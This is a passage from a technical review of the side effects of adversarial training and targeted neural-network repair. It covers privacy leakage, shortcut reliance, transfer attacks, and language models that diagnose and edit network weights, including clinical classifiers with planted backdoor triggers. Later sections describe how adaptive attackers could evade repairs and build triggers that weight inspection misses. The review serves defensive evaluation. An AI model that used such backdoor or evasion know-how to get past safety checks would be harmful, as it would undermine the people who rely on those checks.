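If 90% of training images and 40% of test images are above the threshold, the attack is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

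Song and colleagues also designed a version of the membership attack for robust classifiers, which runs PGD on each image before measuring the confidence. Adversarial retraining protects the training images better than new ones, so PGD lowers confidence more on images the classifier has not seen. On CIFAR-10, the best membership attack was right 57.43% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 75.67% against one trained with PGD. All six defences they tested increased the leakage of membership information, and classifiers trained to tolerate larger changes leaked more.

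However, their results also suggest that robustness is not the direct cause. TRADES, a training method that rewards consistent answers to original and altered images, gave almost the same robust accuracy on test images as standard PGD training (46.50% and 46.61%). But the best attack on the TRADES classifier was right only 67.08% of the time. The two classifiers differed in how closely they fitted their training data. Robust accuracy on training images was 96.08% for the PGD-trained classifier and 76.06% for the TRADES classifier.

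Membership attacks exploit the gap between a classifier's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) proves that, for a simple linear classifier, adversarial training can widen or narrow this gap, depending on the number of training examples and the size of the permitted change to inputs. Both factors also mattered in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A developer can therefore have both robustness and membership privacy in some cases, but in the paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison the robust classifiers always leaked more than the ordinary ones.

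### Reconstructing the training data

Another kind of privacy attack is meant to recreate what the training images looked like. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) started with a plain grey image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise a classifier's score for a chosen class. An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, but the final picture was mostly repeating patterns. An adversarially trained network of the same design took 1,136 steps, and the result looked like a bird. Many meaningless patterns can raise an ordinary network's score, and the search finds one of those first. Adversarial training makes the network ignore such patterns, so its score rises mainly when the image starts to resemble the real object.

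The comparison covered only three networks, and the researchers judged the pictures mainly by eye. A recognisable picture of a bird is also not necessarily a copy of any training photograph. The risk is clearer when each class is one person, because a typical picture of the class reveals that person's face.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, used face classifiers of this kind and counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate classifier could identify the person from it. They first tested the common theory that reconstruction works because the classifier has memorised its training images. The attack failed on a network that had to memorise its training labels because they were randomly assigned. It succeeded for 59.2% of reconstructions from a network trained on images with more than 97% of the pixels removed, compared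 with 63.4% for a similarly accurate network trained on complete images.

They then reversed adversarial training. When altering a photograph of one person makes the network identify it as someone else, their method trains the network to give that new answer instead of the original one. The network is also trained normally on unaltered photographs. This rewards it for using faint patterns that people can't see. In an experiment with ten networks, half trained this way, the reconstruction rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. The method also makes networks easier to fool with small changes.

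This is strong evidence that the features that let a classifier resist small changes also let an attacker reconstruct faces. Hayes's reply therefore covers membership inference but not reconstruction, since a classifier that hasn't overfitted may still depend on recognisable facial features. However, Torp and colleagues started with ordinary networks and made them less robust, so their experiment shows the direction of the effect but not how much more an adversarially retrained face classifier would reveal.

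### Relying on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training against adversarial examples can increase a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. Researchers had often blamed adversarial examples on shortcuts, which suggests that such training should reduce this reliance.

Suppose a bird's shape and its background have the same numerical value in every training image. The classifier could give the shape a weight of 1 and ignore the background. An attacker who can make a change with an overall size of 0.3 would then lower the score by 0.3. If the classifier instead gives each feature a weight of 0.5, the ordinary score is the same, but the attacker has to divide the change between the two. The best attack now lowers the score by only

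0.3 × √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.21.

The objective of adversarial training therefore favours using the background, even though the background says nothing about what the bird is.

If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to 0.3, dividing the weight gives no protection, because the attacker can lower the score by 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3. The background helps only if its values are larger than the shape's. If they are three times as large, the classifier can give the shape no weight and the background a weight of one third, and still produce the same score. The attacker can then lower the score by only 0.1.

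Moayeri and colleagues proved a more general formula for linear models, then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did and were less accurate when the background no longer matched the object. As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger when training limited the overall size of the adversarial changes than when it limited the change to each pixel. When backgrounds in the test images still matched the objects, relying on them improved accuracy under attack. A developer who tests robustness only on images from the original source could therefore mistake greater reliance on backgrounds for better protection against attacks.

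Adversarial retraining on data that still contain a shortcut may strengthen the shortcut. Dankworth and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment seems to contradict this, because PGD retraining largely removed a coloured-square shortcut, but ordinary retraining might have done the same. The combined evidence suggests that a developer who knows about a shortcut should change the training data or penalise the shortcut's use directly.

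### Protecting some classes less than others

Some classes can be much less robust than a model's average robust accuracy suggests. According to *GF-Score* (2026), research from 2021 showed that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes of the same adversarially trained model. Later work found that this pattern is systematic.

Adversarial retraining can create new weaknesses partly because some classes are harder to separate than others. A small change may make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, but not for a ship. If training moves the boundary away from cat images to protect them, the boundary may end up closer to dog images. The average loss gives no special weight to the worst class, so gains on other classes can outweigh a large weakness there. In a medical classifier, the weak class could be malignant tumours.

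*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several ways to narrow the gap. Developers can give weak classes more weight in the loss, require a larger margin between them and competing classes, adjust the strength of the training attack for each class, or train directly for the worst class. These methods are designed to preserve most of the model's overall robustness, but the problem remains open, and *FERD* (2025) still describes large differences between classes as an inevitable result of making models more robust. The 30-point figure is five years old and shows only how large the gap can be, so developers need to measure robust accuracy for each class in their own model.

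### Helping attackers fool other classifiers

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can create adversarial examples on a different one, called a surrogate, and try them on the real target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet networks to find out whether robust networks make better surrogates. They tested transfer on a subset, with four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets. Each design had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack used attributions to find the most influential pixels and could change each colour value by up to 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so a lower figure means a more effective attack:

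| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching from an ordinary surrogate to a robust one reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by about a further 6 points and that of adversarially trained targets by about a further 35. The adversarially trained targets resisted attacks made with ordinary surrogates better than the undefended targets did, but were more vulnerable to attacks made with robust surrogates.

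Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks learn similar, recognisable features. In one example, the attribution map of an adversarially trained network highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's map highlighted feather texture and parts of the background. A change that disrupts the ostrich's shape would affect every network that relies on shape, while a change to fine texture may affect only one. The example seems to conflict with the finding that robust classifiers rely more on backgrounds. The five benchmarks are better evidence about reliance on backgrounds than a few attribution maps, but both findings could be true if robust networks replace fine texture with larger features of both the object and its surroundings.

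The networks behind the 13.16% figure had trained with a limit of 2/255, and the transfer attack could make changes eight times as large, so the figure does not show that robust classifiers fail against the changes they trained to resist. When the researchers attacked the networks directly with PGD, none was more than 12.8% accurate, even with a limit of 5/255. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, where the attack stayed within the training limit, an attack transferred from a robust surrogate was much less effective than a direct one.

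This weakness also differs from the others in that a developer can't avoid it by rejecting adversarial retraining, because an attacker can adversarially train a surrogate or download one. Awad and colleagues released all of theirs. The results are more useful as a warning that a developer who tests a robust classifier only on examples from ordinary surrogates will greatly overestimate its resistance to transferred attacks.

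### Accuracy on ordinary images

The most common objection to adversarial retraining is that it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the 2019 experiments by Song and colleagues, PGD training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by almost 8 points, from 95.01% to 87.25%. However, the model that led the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 was 93.6% accurate on such images, only 1.4 points below the network that Song and colleagues trained without PGD.

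That comparison is too favourable to the robust model, which builds on a large network trained on 500 million images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images, would probably do better than 95%. But the improvement from 87% to almost 94% shows that much of the original loss was avoidable, and robustness also increased greatly.

The loss can be much larger for developers without such resources. The 36 ImageNet networks that Awad and colleagues trained were between 50.1% and 72.35% accurate on unaltered images, even though the training limit was only 2/255. The study does not list the ordinary versions' accuracy alongside these figures. However, ResNet50, a standard design, usually reaches about 75% with ordinary training, and the adversarially trained version scored 60.59%, so the loss was probably close to 15 points.

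Accuracy increased with network size in some families but not others. Among vision transformers that divide images in the same way, it rose from 59.89% for the smallest to 72.35% for the largest. Among the three largest EfficientNetV2 networks, it fell from 68.11% to 66.53% as size increased. The leaderboard's best ImageNet model reached 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images with a limit twice as large, so these networks are far from the best that adversarial training can achieve.

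### Keeping the old classifier

A developer can try to avoid the accuracy loss by adding a robust part to the old network and using it only when needed. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepPatch*, do this for convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each respond to a particular pattern. The method works as follows:

1. It switches off each filter in turn and measures the network's accuracy on altered images. It then selects the 25% of filters whose removal helps most or does the least harm.
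2. It creates a replacement for each selected filter and trains only the replacements, using both ordinary and altered images. The original filters stay in the network unchanged.
3. When a new image arrives, it runs both sets of filters in the first patched layer and calculates how often a unit is active in one set but not the other.
4. If this share is above a threshold, the whole network uses the replacements. Otherwise it uses the original filters and gives exactly the same answer as before.

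The threshold is halfway between the average shares for ordinary and altered validation images. If those averages were 10% and 50%, the network would switch to the replacements when the share exceeded 30%.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepPatch kept accuracy on unaltered images at 93.53% and raised average accuracy across unaltered images and six levels of blur from 42.29% to 74.90%. It made the network about 25% larger. RobOT, a method that retrains the whole network on selected altered images, reached a similar average of 75.93% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 85.66%. In the other networks that Wei and colleagues tested, DeepPatch also preserved almost all of the accuracy on unaltered images, and they report similar benefits for rotated or shifted images.

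DeepPatch's weak point is its switch between original and replacement filters. It was only 61.46% accurate at the second-lightest level of blur, compared with 76.40% at the next level up. Wei and colleagues found that the network used its original filters for almost all of the most lightly blurred images and moved to the replacements as the blur increased. At the second level, it probably still used the original filters for many images they couldn't handle. RobOT, which has no switch, was 81.39% accurate at that level.

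An attacker could exploit this by searching for a change that fools the original filters without triggering the switch. The blur and rotation tests involved no such search, so they show better performance on degraded images but provide little evidence about security. A developer would need to test with an adaptive attack that targets the filters and the switch together before making a stronger claim about security.

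### Effects that more data can reduce

More training data should help most against membership inference, because that attack depends on the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. A developer can also reduce the gap by stopping training early or choosing a method such as TRADES. This weakness therefore comes largely from training on too little data for too long, though the adversarial objective often widens the gap.

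Excess invariance comes from the training objective itself. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinite supply of centred digits might contain none of their altered images. A classifier could give the required answer for every permitted change to every digit in the data and still classify a 5 as a 3. The developer has to permit different changes or train on examples with corrected labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

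More data from the same source would not remove the incentive to use backgrounds either, because the formula that Moayeri and colleagues proved describes the average loss over all possible inputs, which a developer with unlimited data would minimise. The developer needs images in which the background no longer predicts the label. Reconstruction and transfer also seem to depend on the recognisable features that adversarial training rewards, so extra data may not reduce them, but neither of the recent studies tested this.

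The accuracy loss comes from both the stricter objective and limits on data and network size. When Song and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training images the same and raised the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.74% to 87.25%. A stricter objective therefore lowers accuracy for a given amount of data, although the newer leaderboard models show that more data and larger networks can recover much of the loss. The cause of the differences between classes is less clear. Extra images of a weak class might help, but if two classes look alike, protecting one may still worsen results on the other.

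## New weaknesses after targeted repair

Adversarial retraining can change every weight in a network, so it could have side effects. Supporters of targeted repair expect fewer, because a repair aimed at the cause of an error leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged. This reasoning depends on the developer having found the real cause, and on the rest of the classifier working properly once that cause is gone.

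### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most tests of shortcut removal use data with a single known shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, or a country object, such as a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images. They vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

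A little arithmetic shows how a correct repair could make such a classifier worse. Suppose that its score is

0.3 × shape + 0.4 × background + 0.4 × object,

where each cue is +1 if it looks urban and −1 if it looks rural, and a positive score means "urban car". A sedan in an alley next to a cow scores 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the classifier gets it right. If an edit removes the background term and changes nothing else, the score becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the answer is wrong. The background had been cancelling out the cow. Before the edit, the classifier failed only when both cues were misleading, which is 25% of a test set where every combination is equally common. It now fails whenever the object is misleading, which is 50%. The edit did exactly what the developer intended, and accuracy on this test set fell from 75% to 50%.

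Retraining can also make a model rely more on the remaining shortcut. If the developer makes the background useless for predicting the label, the object still predicts it, and the model may use the object more. Li and colleagues found this pattern in many existing methods, including ones designed to remove shortcuts. The usual measure, accuracy on the worst group of images, can hide the pattern because it covers only images where both cues are misleading. They therefore also measured how far accuracy fell when only the background was unusual and when only the object was.

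Li and colleagues found a natural example in ImageNet. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton images in the validation set has one, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the shortcut. When they put a similar watermark on every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. All the other models they tested, including some trained on billions of images, also relied on the watermark, though usually less than ResNet-50 did.

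One of these models had trained on images redrawn in different styles, a method meant to stop classifiers from relying on texture:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark, all classes (points) | Change with watermark, cartons only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| Redrawn images | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |

The last column fits the idea that the model replaced one shortcut with another. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is six images. The watermark also reduced overall accuracy less after training on redrawn images, although that model's accuracy was already lower without the watermark. UrbanCars gives a cleaner test because the researchers controlled both shortcuts.

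Li and colleagues' own remedy alters the training images for every known shortcut at once, so the developer has to know what kinds of shortcut the data contain. Later research has not removed this requirement. *MiMu* (2025) introduces another method for handling several shortcuts and says that how they affect one another is still unknown. In some of its tests, combining a weak shortcut with a strong one seemed to make the model rely less on the strong one, so amplification is not inevitable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any set of altered images covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. It also cites a proof that training data alone are not generally enough to identify shortcuts, because two causal explanations can fit the same data equally well but differ on which feature will stay reliable.

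### Correcting only some inputs

An edit that suppresses a feature acts on every input, which is why a classifier repaired with P-ClArC misclassified most images in the class being repaired. A developer can try to avoid this by correcting only the inputs that seem to need it. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) applied this idea to hospital discharge summaries. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, decided whether each patient had a given disease. The researchers tested 16 diseases that doctors diagnose the same way in men and women. When they changed only the word for the patient's gender, the model's answer changed for between 9.7% (gout) and 53.5% (hypertension) of the documents.

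The method doesn't look for the gender word. It takes the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and compares this margin in an early layer with the margin in the last one:

1. If the two layers prefer different answers, it leaves the output alone.
2. If they agree and the margin grows by more than a threshold, it pushes the output further towards that answer.
3. If they agree on "yes" but the margin hardly grows, it pushes the output towards "no".
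4. If they agree on "no" and the margin hardly grows, it leaves the output alone.

Each push changes the final margin by 2α times the early-layer margin, where α sets the strength. Suppose "yes" leads by 0.8 in the early layer and by 0.6 at the end. The margin has not grown, so with α = 0.5 the method subtracts 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. This makes the final margin −0.2 and changes the answer to "no".

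The method corrected 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct predictions. Because the model had far more correct predictions than errors, the method broke roughly one prediction for every two it fixed. The published rates and the net gain of 201 imply that it fixed about 390 and broke about 190. When the researchers applied the correction to all documents, it broke 6.4% of the correct "yes" answers, compared with 0.1% when they applied it only to selected documents. FairSteer, which corrects a prediction only when a trained detector finds signs of bias, fixed 11.0% of errors and broke 1.5% of correct predictions on a slightly smaller set of documents. It also needed pairs of documents that differ only in the biasing feature.

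On average, the corrections made the model less dependent on gender. The share of answers that changed when the gender word did fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and to 38.0% for hypertension. But it rose from 30.2% to 33.8% for venous insufficiency and from 24.4% to 27.8% for high triglycerides. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice that the repair had made the problem worse for these two diseases.

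### Explanations that miss shortcuts or invent them

All these repairs can have side effects even when the developer understands the error correctly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how often common kinds of explanation lead to the right diagnosis.

The researchers trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier relied on the mark, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every mark and every class.

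The researchers then gave both kinds of classifier images with the tag and made heatmaps using four attribution methods. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0. The table gives the range of average scores across the four methods:

| Images | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier does not rely on the tag |
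|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier depended on it. A developer who trusted these maps could easily try to repair a shortcut that did not exist. None of the four heatmap methods reliably revealed a dependence on background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

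Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave a flawed classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more doubtful but not enough to reject it. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so it works only if the user already suspects the right concept.

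These results cover image classifiers and explanation methods from before 2022. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. Still, a repair that starts from an artefact people have confirmed, such as the coloured patches beside skin lesions, is much safer than one that starts from whatever a heatmap highlights. A simple way to confirm a suspected artefact is to add it to new images and check whether the classifier's answers change.

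Knowing where a network stores something may not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied this for facts in language models. A common way to locate a fact is to corrupt the input, then restore the activity of one part of the network at a time and see which part brings back the right answer. The researchers found that this method did not help them choose which layer to edit when replacing a fact with a new one. Edits often worked in layers where the method had not located the fact.

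This seems to conflict with the backdoor experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which editing the top-ranked units worked but editing random ones did not. However, the two studies differed in how they located the cause, which networks they used and what kinds of error they studied. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating how much an edit to each layer would help, instead of trying to find where the network stores the feature.

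### Language models that edit weights

Most repair methods are designed for one kind of flaw. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that a general-purpose language model could diagnose and repair networks by reading their weights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a network's raw weights and asked it to work out what the network did and change it without training. In one test, a small network controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The network failed in all 256 attempts. After Astra changed 3.5% of its weights, the network succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) accepts this measurement but points out that it covers only one task and one edit.

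Their best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra looked for the direction in the model's internal activity that separated repetitive text from productive text. Call this direction u. Astra then changed selected columns of weights, w, in two layers to

w − α(uᵀw)u.

The term uᵀw measures how much a column pushes the model towards repetition. With α = 1, the edit removes that push. Astra used α = 6, which reverses it, so a push of +1 becomes −5. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after a change to 0.016% of its weights.

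This is a rank-one edit, much like those Santurkar and colleagues made to image classifiers. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) used Astra's direction but let a linear program choose the columns and strengths. The resulting edit scored about as well while changing roughly an eighth as many weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), a reply by researchers at UC San Diego, shows that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Astra's main contribution was therefore to find the cause and choose a suitable edit, not to invent a new kind of edit.

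Astra's diagnoses were not always reliable. In all four attempts, it failed to tell from the weights alone which of two copies of a language model had learned to agree with its user. Franzen (2026) notes in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the experiments also did not establish that direct editing works better than conventional training.

### Repairing networks that screen radiotherapy requests

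Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, made that comparison on small classifiers with known flaws. Each classifier read eight numbers from a request for head-and-neck radiotherapy, such as dose goals and tissue volumes. It then sent the request either to automated planning or to specialists. The protocol required specialists to see a request if at least one of four rules applied:

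- The dose requested for the target was higher than the maximum allowed there.
- Too much of the jaw lay inside the target to stay within the jaw's dose limit.
- The limit for the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed.
- The request named a structure that was missing from the patient's file.

The main networks had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, with 433 weights and biases in total. The researchers planted flaws through the training data. For some networks, one rule applied in the training data only when another did too, so the network could ignore the first rule and still get every training case right. Others learned a cord threshold that was wrong by 3 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose). A third group learned a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. There were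 21 networks in all, three for each of six flaws and three with no planted flaw.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the protocol and the weights as text. It had no data and could not run code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation and return the smallest correction. The researchers then tested every corrected network on about 420,000 requests. The last two columns list the three networks of each kind in order:

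| Planted flaw | Correct verdicts | Weights and biases changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-dose rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 3; 3; 39 | 0; 0; 0 |
| Jaw rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 21; 24; 53 | 0; 0; 0 |
| Cord rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 5; 4; 3 | 0; 0; 0 |
| Missing-structure rule ignored | 3 of 3 | 1; 1; 1 | 0; 0; 0 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3; 1; 2 | 2; 18; 0 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1; 1; 0 | 1,181; 0; 0 |
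| None | 2 of 3 | 0; 0; 2 | 0; 0; 2,018 |

Opus 5.5 named the flaw in 16 of the 18 flawed networks (89%, 95% confidence interval 67% to 97%). It repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 numbers, and 14 of the repairs broke no correct decision in the test. The other two repairs sent a total of 20 requests to specialists unnecessarily. Random changes of the same number and size left an average error of 51% on the affected requests, so the repairs worked because Opus 5.5 chose the right weights and values.

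The shifted threshold shows how a network's weights can reveal a flaw. A unit that compares the cord limit with the lowest achievable dose switches on when the shortfall exceeds

−10b/w Gy,

where b is the unit's bias and w is its weight for the achievable dose. If w is 2 and b is −0.54, the unit ignores any shortfall below 2.7 Gy. Raising b to zero makes it respond to every shortfall. Opus 5.5 calculated these switching points and repaired all three networks by changing only biases.

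Each ignored rule or shifted threshold was visible in single units. The same flaws showed up in simple statistics, although the researchers chose those statistics knowing which flaws they had planted. Testing the networks against the written protocol separated every flawed network from every healthy one, including those with triggers. Opus 5.5 was therefore more useful for repair than for detection.

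### When the diagnosis was wrong

The two largest failures in the table came from false diagnoses. Opus 5.5 reported that one trigger network and one healthy network misapplied the jaw rule, but neither did. In both cases it had run out of its allowed reasoning, the researchers had told it to answer with what it had, and it marked its answer as unfinished. Changing one number in the trigger network broke 1,181 correct decisions and left the trigger in place. Each of these errors sent automated planning a request that specialists should have seen. Changing two numbers in the healthy network broke 2,018 decisions.

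A small edit is therefore not necessarily safe. The 17 edits to flawed networks broke 1,201 correct decisions, 1,181 of them because of one false diagnosis. Both harmful edits would have failed a test against the protocol, and Nusrat and Nusrat recommend against applying any edit without such a test. But many classifiers have no written protocol, and a developer who has one can often find the flaw without reading the weights.

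Opus 5.5 also had trouble recognising healthy networks. Of five, including two from an earlier round, it cleared only two without the researchers forcing an answer. It called a third healthy when forced to answer, but described that answer as tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised a false alarm on a healthy network, and its edit broke 249 correct decisions.

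A successful repair can also leave a different flaw untouched. Four networks from the earlier round had learned to ignore the jaw rule, and Opus 5.5 corrected this in all four. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the same networks also sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. The researchers had not planted this flaw, and Opus 5.5 did not report it.

### When the diagnosis was right

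To separate diagnosis from repair, Nusrat and Nusrat wrote a script that received the name of the broken rule. It built an exact detector for the rule in the network's least active units and added a strong vote for sending the request to specialists. They also fine-tuned each network on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol, using two training schedules with five runs each:

| Fix | Networks repaired | Weights and biases changed | Correct decisions broken |
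|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by Opus 5.5 | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53 | None in 14 of the 16 repairs; 2 and 18 in the others |
| Script told which rule was broken | 18 of 18 | – | None in 12 networks; up to 5,074 in the other 6 |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | Median 32, up to 2,538 |
| Fine-tuning, original schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | Median 3, up to 114 |

The script started with the right diagnosis but still broke decisions in a third of the networks, because it did not account for the units' other functions. Opus 5.5's repairs did less damage, apparently because it had to fit its edit to each network.

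Fine-tuning on the original schedule repaired every network in every run, including the three with triggers, and usually broke only a few decisions. It had the advantage of labelled requests that included the cases hidden during the original training. But the protocol supplies those labels automatically, so a developer with this task could do the same. The best argument for the edits is that a specialist can read the three changed numbers and check their purpose. Fine-tuning changes almost every number in the network, so the developer can judge it only by testing.

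Some edits worked in the main test but had a defect it could not detect. To rebuild an ignored rule, Opus 5.5 sometimes wrote very large weights, up to 20 million. Developers often run networks in a 16-bit format to save time and memory, and the usual version can only hold numbers up to about 65,000. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in this format, including two of the three jaw-rule repairs in the main test.

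In almost all of these failures, the network's score became undefined for every request. An undefined score is not above zero, so the network sent everything to automated planning, including every request that specialists should have seen. Accuracy fell to 24.8%. A repair to the target-dose rule, with weights of 50,000, failed only partially. Accuracy fell to 78.5%, and almost all of the errors were again missed referrals to specialists. Developers can avoid this by limiting the size of the weights and testing the repaired network in the format it will run in.

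The study provides little evidence about large classifiers. Opus 5.5 also repaired four networks with up to 4,801 weights and biases, but all four had the same flaw, which a simple statistic could detect. Medical image classifiers have millions of weights, and nobody can write their task as four rules.

### Which repairs have faced an adaptive attack

Nusrat and Nusrat tested each of the 16 repairs on about 20 million more random requests. Twelve repairs broke no decisions on these requests, so by the 3/n rule, each has a rate of newly broken decisions below about 0.15 per million, with 95% confidence. This is very strong evidence about random requests, but not about requests that an attacker chooses. These networks are small enough for a verifier to cover every possible request and either prove that the network follows the protocol or return a counterexample. The researchers did not run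 a verifier, although they expected formal methods to do better than Opus 5.5 on networks this small.

Most other repairs have faced even less demanding tests. You et al. found that HUDD often made classifiers easier to attack and that INNER's effect varied between datasets, but they used general attacks rather than adaptive ones that exploit the details of the repair. Against a rank-one edit, for example, an adaptive attacker could search for a new version of the trigger whose key barely overlaps with the edited key. The edit would hardly change the network's response to this version, so it might still work. Against selective correction, the attacker would look for errors that don't activate the correction, as with DeepPatch's switch.

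| Repair | Attack or test after the repair | Adapted to the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy edits by Opus 5.5 | Random requests | No |
| Selective correction of clinical text | Ordinary documents and changes to the biasing words | No |
| Yang and colleagues' rank-one edits | The planted logo at several strengths and positions | No |
| Santurkar and colleagues' "iPod" edit | The same written word on household objects | No |
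| Sun and colleagues' edits | Adversarial examples made before the repair | No |
| Dankworth and colleagues' rule-based retraining | Adversarial examples apparently made against the original networks | No |
| DefEnSyn's inserted programs | Attackers who could query the defended network but not see inside it | Partly |
| PatchPro's patches | A proof covering every permitted change to the listed images | Yes, but only for the listed images |

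Adversarial retraining has a better record here. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' method with full knowledge of how it worked, but did not reduce its robustness below the claimed level. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors also attacked the retrained classifier directly, which let the researchers measure how much harder its failures had become to find. Without comparable tests of edited classifiers, the lack of reported new attacks on them is not evidence that such attacks would fail.

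Inspecting a network's weights cannot replace these tests. Nusrat and Nusrat cite earlier work showing that an attacker can build triggers that no efficient inspection would reveal.

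## What each kind of fix costs

A repair that changes three weights can take far less computing than adversarial retraining, which runs an attack throughout training. Developers also need data and labels, time from people who understand the errors, and further testing of the classifier after the fix. They have to repeat much of this work whenever a new error turns up.

### Computing for adversarial retraining

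In ordinary training, the algorithm makes one pass for each batch of images, running them forward through the network to get the loss and then working backwards to get the gradients. PGD requires a similar pass for every step of the attack. With ten steps, the algorithm makes ten passes to build the adversarial examples and one more to adjust the weights, so a training run that would take 10 hours takes about 110. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it would take about 80.

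The true ratio can be lower because an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. Computing the weight gradients is roughly a third of the work in a full pass, so software that skips them would cut the 110 hours to about 77. Once trained, the classifier takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

A one-step attack moves every pixel by the full permitted amount at once. Training with it needs two passes per batch, or about 20 hours in the same example. However, it can cause what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes more robust for a while, then suddenly loses almost all of its accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy against the one-step attack stays high, so a developer who monitors only that attack won't notice the failure.

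Suppose the network classifies an image correctly as long as a score is above zero. The score is 1.0 on the original image, −0.5 after half of the permitted change and 0.8 after all of it. The one-step attack makes the full change at once, where the score is 0.8, so it gives the training algorithm little to correct. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the error in the middle. The developer has to run PGD on a few held-out images at regular intervals to catch the collapse, and keep the last version of the network from before it. Starting the attack from a random point makes a collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

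### Running times of sixteen other methods

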